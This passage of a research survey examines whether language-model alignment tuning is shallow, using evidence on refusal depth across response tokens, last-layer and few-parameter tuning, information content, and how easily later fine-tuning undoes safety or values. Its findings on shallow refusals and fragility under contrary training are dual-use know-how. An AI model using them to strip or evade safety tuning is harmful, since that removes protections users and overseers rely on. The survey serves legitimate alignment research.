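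To get from "it transfers" to "it is shallow", one needs an extra premise: a deep change would probably have failed to transfer between the same models by the same method. In terms of probabilities,

$$\frac{P(\text{shallow}\mid\text{transfer})}{P(\text{deep}\mid\text{transfer})}=\frac{P(\text{shallow})}{P(\text{deep})}\times\frac{P(\text{transfer}\mid\text{shallow})}{P(\text{transfer}\mid\text{deep})}$$

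If shallow changes transfer 90% of the time and deep ones 10%, a successful transfer raises the odds that the tuning is shallow by a factor of nine. If deep changes transfer 60% of the time instead, it raises those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

The proxy-tuning results on Llama 2 gave some support to the premise that only stylistic changes transfer, because the shift worked much better on open-ended instructions than on code. The later Qwen2.5 results on mathematics weaken that premise, since they show that changes well beyond style can transfer too.

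A transfer can be informative when the thing transferred is very small. A fixed activation direction in Qwen2.5 7B is 3,584 numbers, about 7 kilobytes at the usual precision. If adding it produces a behaviour, 7 kilobytes were enough to elicit that behaviour from the recipient. But the same would be true of a direction computed in the recipient itself, so the evidence for shallowness comes from the direction's size, not its portability. A logit shift has no such size limit because the donor recomputes it at every token.

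### How far into a response the change reaches

Measuring depth directly is therefore better. Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, then compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions at each position in those answers. Both models diverged from their chat versions much more over the first few tokens than later.

The chat models' refusals also begin in nearly the same way every time. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Starting the base models' responses with a phrase like this made most of the responses safe. The table shows how often the base models still responded harmfully.

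| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| **"I apologize"** | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| **"I am unable"** | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| **"I apologize, but I cannot"** | 2.1% | 1.0% |

This fits the AlignBeam results, where a fixed refusal opening did about as well as mixing in an aligned model's predictions.

Base models have already learnt from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so tuning has little to correct after the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related proof that, under its assumptions, supervised tuning and DPO mainly change the early tokens and leave later predictions close to the base model's.

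Different training can also change later parts of the response. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version by measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports a high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and a low one on general prompts. Shallow refusals therefore result from common training methods rather than from a fixed property of language models.

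Alignment can also look shallower in a model's outputs than in its internal states. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points within a response, and read the hidden states there. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart further into the text. The hidden states evidently still encode the harm, even when it barely affects the next-token predictions. Some of that information may come from pretraining.

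For reasoning, the opening of a response matters, but most of the gain comes later. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 4B Base with a version they trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They then changed some of the base model's tokens as it worked through 120 competition problems.

| Change to the base model's output | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
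|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10.0% | 0% |
| **Start with "Alright"** | 13.2% | 35% |
| **Use the base model's own top choice wherever the two models' top choices differ** | 14.7% | 51% |
| **Use the trained model's top choice at those places** | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| **Use the trained model throughout** | 19.3% | 100% |

The third row also starts with "Alright". In the fourth row, the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but they nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. These tokens weren't confined to the beginning of the response. Their small share also doesn't measure how much the model learned, since it has to process the whole response to select each token.

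### Layers and parameters

Chen and colleagues asked how much of alignment a change to the final linear layer can reproduce. They froze the rest of the base model, then trained an adjustment $\Delta W$ to that layer so that its predictions matched the chat model's:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\operatorname{softmax}(W_a h^a_t)\,\|\,\operatorname{softmax}((W_b+\Delta W)\,h^b_t)\right)$$

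Here $h^a_t$ and $h^b_t$ are the final hidden states of the aligned and base models at token $t$, and $W_a$ and $W_b$ are their final layers. Since the hidden states don't change, the base model processes the preceding text exactly as before. The table shows how much of the gap to the chat model this closed, calculated from their scores.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| **AdvBench** (harmful requests) | 100% | 100% |
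| **ToxiGen** (toxic text) | 100% | 100% |
| **TruthfulQA** (misleading questions) | 94% | 67% |
| **GSM** (arithmetic word problems) | 53% | 62% |

The adjusted layer brought the divergence from the chat model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but not later. In one arithmetic problem, the adjusted model copied the chat model's orderly steps and then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

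The perfect scores on harmful requests have two possible explanations. The base model's hidden states may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so that the last layer only has to turn that distinction into a refusal. Or the adjusted model may also refuse harmless requests, which AdvBench can't test because it contains none. Learning to chat doesn't automatically make a model refuse harmful requests. In the same experiments, tuning Llama 2 7B on *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples raised its rate of harmful responses on AdvBench from 66% to 84%.

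The final layer is also not very small, with about 131 million parameters in Llama 2 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only this layer gave worse scores than other changes of similar or smaller size. They also see no reason why superficial knowledge should be limited to what a linear layer can read.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on arithmetic problems, which raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. Supervised tuning of the same 13 parameters raised it to 83%. On six mathematics tests, many of them harder, training 196 parameters produced 87% of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion.

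Each of these 13 numbers scales a fixed pattern of changes rather than a single weight, and the method can apply these patterns to matrices throughout the model. A change with very few trained parameters can therefore still reach every layer. The starting model had already learnt to follow instructions, and it scores 88.2% on the same problems in another of the paper's comparisons, so part of the gain from 76% may come from format. Qwen also needed fewer parameters than Llama, perhaps because its pretraining included similar problems.

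Evidence on which layers matter is mixed. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied hidden states from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into its base model, one layer at a time. This made the base model favour responses that people preferred, and the effect was concentrated in the middle layers. But a middle layer's hidden states also reflect any changes in earlier layers, so the result doesn't show that tuning changed only the middle layers. The study also used only one small model and 80 pairs of responses.

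Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, avoided this problem by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. He tested whether models could judge the truth of statements, including ones with negations. Linear detectors could distinguish true from false statements almost perfectly using any model's hidden states, but several base models answered badly. Tuning corrected their answers through changes in the middle layers. When the task was to tell human writing from AI writing, tuning made the answers worse on average. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage of tuning, the changes responsible were in the early layers. Both results fit the idea that tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already represents, but the changes weren't confined to the last stages of processing.

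Writing style seems easier to isolate. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) averaged the difference between tuned and base hidden states to get one direction. Removing that direction while the tuned model generated text made the text less recognisably AI-like without retraining.

### How much information tuning adds

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as

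$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\left\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\right\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or add-on it contains, compressed where possible, but not the model or standard software libraries. If a 500-byte prompt gets a model to 70% on arithmetic, the complexity of reaching 70% is at most about 500 bytes. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available.

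Nobody can compute the true minimum length, because a shorter program might always exist. The researchers therefore tried many prompts, datasets and add-ons and recorded the best score at each length. The table lists the highest scores they report at each stage of training.

| Model | GSM8K (arithmetic) | IFEval (explicit instructions) | Program length at which scores levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
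| **OLMo 3 7B, random weights** | 1.1% | 26.6% | – |
| **OLMo 3 7B, pretrained** | 67.6% | 68.5% | 0.6 MB for GSM8K, 3 MB for IFEval |
| **SmolLM3 3B, pretrained** | 58.4% | 49.6% | 6.2 GB for GSM8K |
| **SmolLM3 3B, after tuning** | 82.8% | 70.5% | About 1 KB |

Tuning can add almost no information and still matter a great deal in use, partly because pretraining has already made good scores possible. But no program the researchers tried brought the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4% on arithmetic, while its developers' tuning reached 82.8% using much more data, including GSM8K's training problems. The measurements therefore show that a modest score takes little information, but they don't show that the full effect of tuning does. They also don't cover refusals or values.

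Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, make the main case against treating all tuning as superficial. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data and found that accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. With $b=5$, for example, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. This held for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several facts. When they sorted Llama 3's mistakes by type, formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

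They also compared Llama 3 8B tuned on *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples with the same model tuned on 1,000 arithmetic solutions. The *LIMA* version solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the arithmetic version solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o judged the *LIMA* version's responses better 84.4% of the time. Researchers who rely on such judgements can easily mistake a good style for successful tuning, so a high win rate is also poor evidence that a delta has transferred more than style.

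But steady improvement with more data doesn't show that tuning creates new abilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target score because some scores take more information to reach than others. Some of the extra data may also make an existing ability more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B got right only after reinforcement learning. The untuned model solved each of them at least once in 64 tries. In a separate run, most of the internal change happened in the first 50 training steps and mainly affected format. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the grading ignored format.

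The number of examples is also a poor measure of useful information. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised tuning makes a model store every detail of the example solutions, relevant or not, whereas a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per response. They trained on 7,500 arithmetic problems three times, with four responses per problem each time, so by their argument the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A large dataset can thus teach a model very little beyond what it could already do.

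### How easily further training undoes it

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fragility of tuning to the small size of its dataset. The paper treats a model as a compressor of all its training data. In this theory, a small amount of new training disturbs the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as tuning, new training should disturb the fit to the tuning data about a thousand times more than the fit to the pretraining data.

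The experimental results go in the direction the theory predicts. Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B models with more safety tuning were safer at first, but their safety fell faster after a small amount of contrary training. The same happened with models tuned to write positive film reviews, so the fragility isn't specific to safety. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. The theory relies on a simplified account of how models compress text, and none of the models tested had more than 7 billion parameters.

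Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how the probability of an aligned response, $S$, changes during supervised tuning. They separate the effect of the new training data from a "rebound" that depends on the model's current state. In the simplest case, at one token position, the rebound is

$$F_{\text{rebound}}=-S\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^{+})^2+(1-S)\sum_i(\tilde\pi_i^{-})^2$$

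where $\tilde\pi_i^{+}$ is the probability of token $i$ among aligned responses and $\tilde\pi_i^{-}$ is its probability among the rest. Suppose 90% of responses are aligned and the others are spread evenly over four first tokens. If every aligned response starts with the same token, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.875. If the aligned responses are also spread evenly over four tokens, it is only −0.2. Stock refusals should therefore be easier to undo than varied ones.

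The researchers tested this by tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe responses, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models tuned on the narrower sets lost their safety faster in later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions. The result suggests that two meanings of "shallow", affecting mainly the first tokens and being easily undone, are related, because tuning that relies on a few standard openings is also easier to undo.

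However, a model's behaviour can understate how much of its tuning remains. After later training had returned the models to roughly their original safety scores, they relearnt the safe behaviour faster if their first round of safety tuning had been longer. Models tuned on positive or negative film reviews showed the same pattern, as did models trained to misbehave and then corrected. The theory covers only supervised tuning, and the researchers didn't measure the rebound directly.

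Values are sometimes much harder to change, depending on the training data. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on subjects such as immigration. Supervised tuning set these positions early. On one dataset, Llama 3 3B became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Preference tuning on a standard dataset usually changed the models' positions much less. But the preferred and rejected responses in that dataset expressed similar values, so the small change doesn't show that the models' values were durable. Preference tuning did change them when the dataset was built so that the two responses expressed clearly different values.

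In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used supervised tuning on survey answers from Democrats and Republicans to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, then tried to restore a balance. A second round of supervised tuning on a roughly even mix of answers worked for every copy. DPO on an even mix left them close to where they started, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers. For some copies, training sequences that included another kind of reinforcement learning failed with every mix. The same leaning can therefore be easy or hard to undo, depending on the method.

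The same study gives a reason not to assume that alignment tuning is shallow because it is portable. The researchers trained smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo series on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B models with learned leanings. The smaller models picked up those leanings even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Learning from a teacher's outputs isn't the same as receiving a delta, but the result shows that a preference can be portable and still resist some attempts to remove it.

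### Style, refusal, reasoning and values

The table summarises how far the evidence supports each meaning for four things that tuning changes.

| | Mainly the first tokens | Few layers or parameters | Little information | Easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Style** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, for positive or negative tone |
| **Refusal** | Yes, with standard tuning | Yes, for plainly harmful requests | Probably, but not measured directly | Yes, after supervised tuning |
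| **Reasoning** | No | Few parameters can be enough, but the last layer isn't | Depends on the target score | Untested |
| **Values** | Untested | Untested | Untested | Depends on the method |

Style comes closest to being shallow in every sense, though changes in style extend beyond the first tokens. The token comparisons behind URIAL showed that these changes become rarer later in a response but do not disappear.

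The evidence on refusal is strong, but it comes mostly from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer and from obviously harmful requests. Deciding whether to answer an ambiguous request may depend on more of the model. Laubrock's results on truth and authorship suggest that other judgements do.

Calling tuning simply shallow or deep is misleading, as reasoning shows. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning by training only a few hundred parameters, but the improvement affects choices throughout a long solution, and replacing the final layer alone is not enough to reproduce it.

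Values are the least understood of the four, although they matter most for deciding whether alignment itself is shallow. The experiments measured models' answers to opinion questions. They didn't test whether the same values guide a model's decisions during a long task, or how many layers or how much information that would take.
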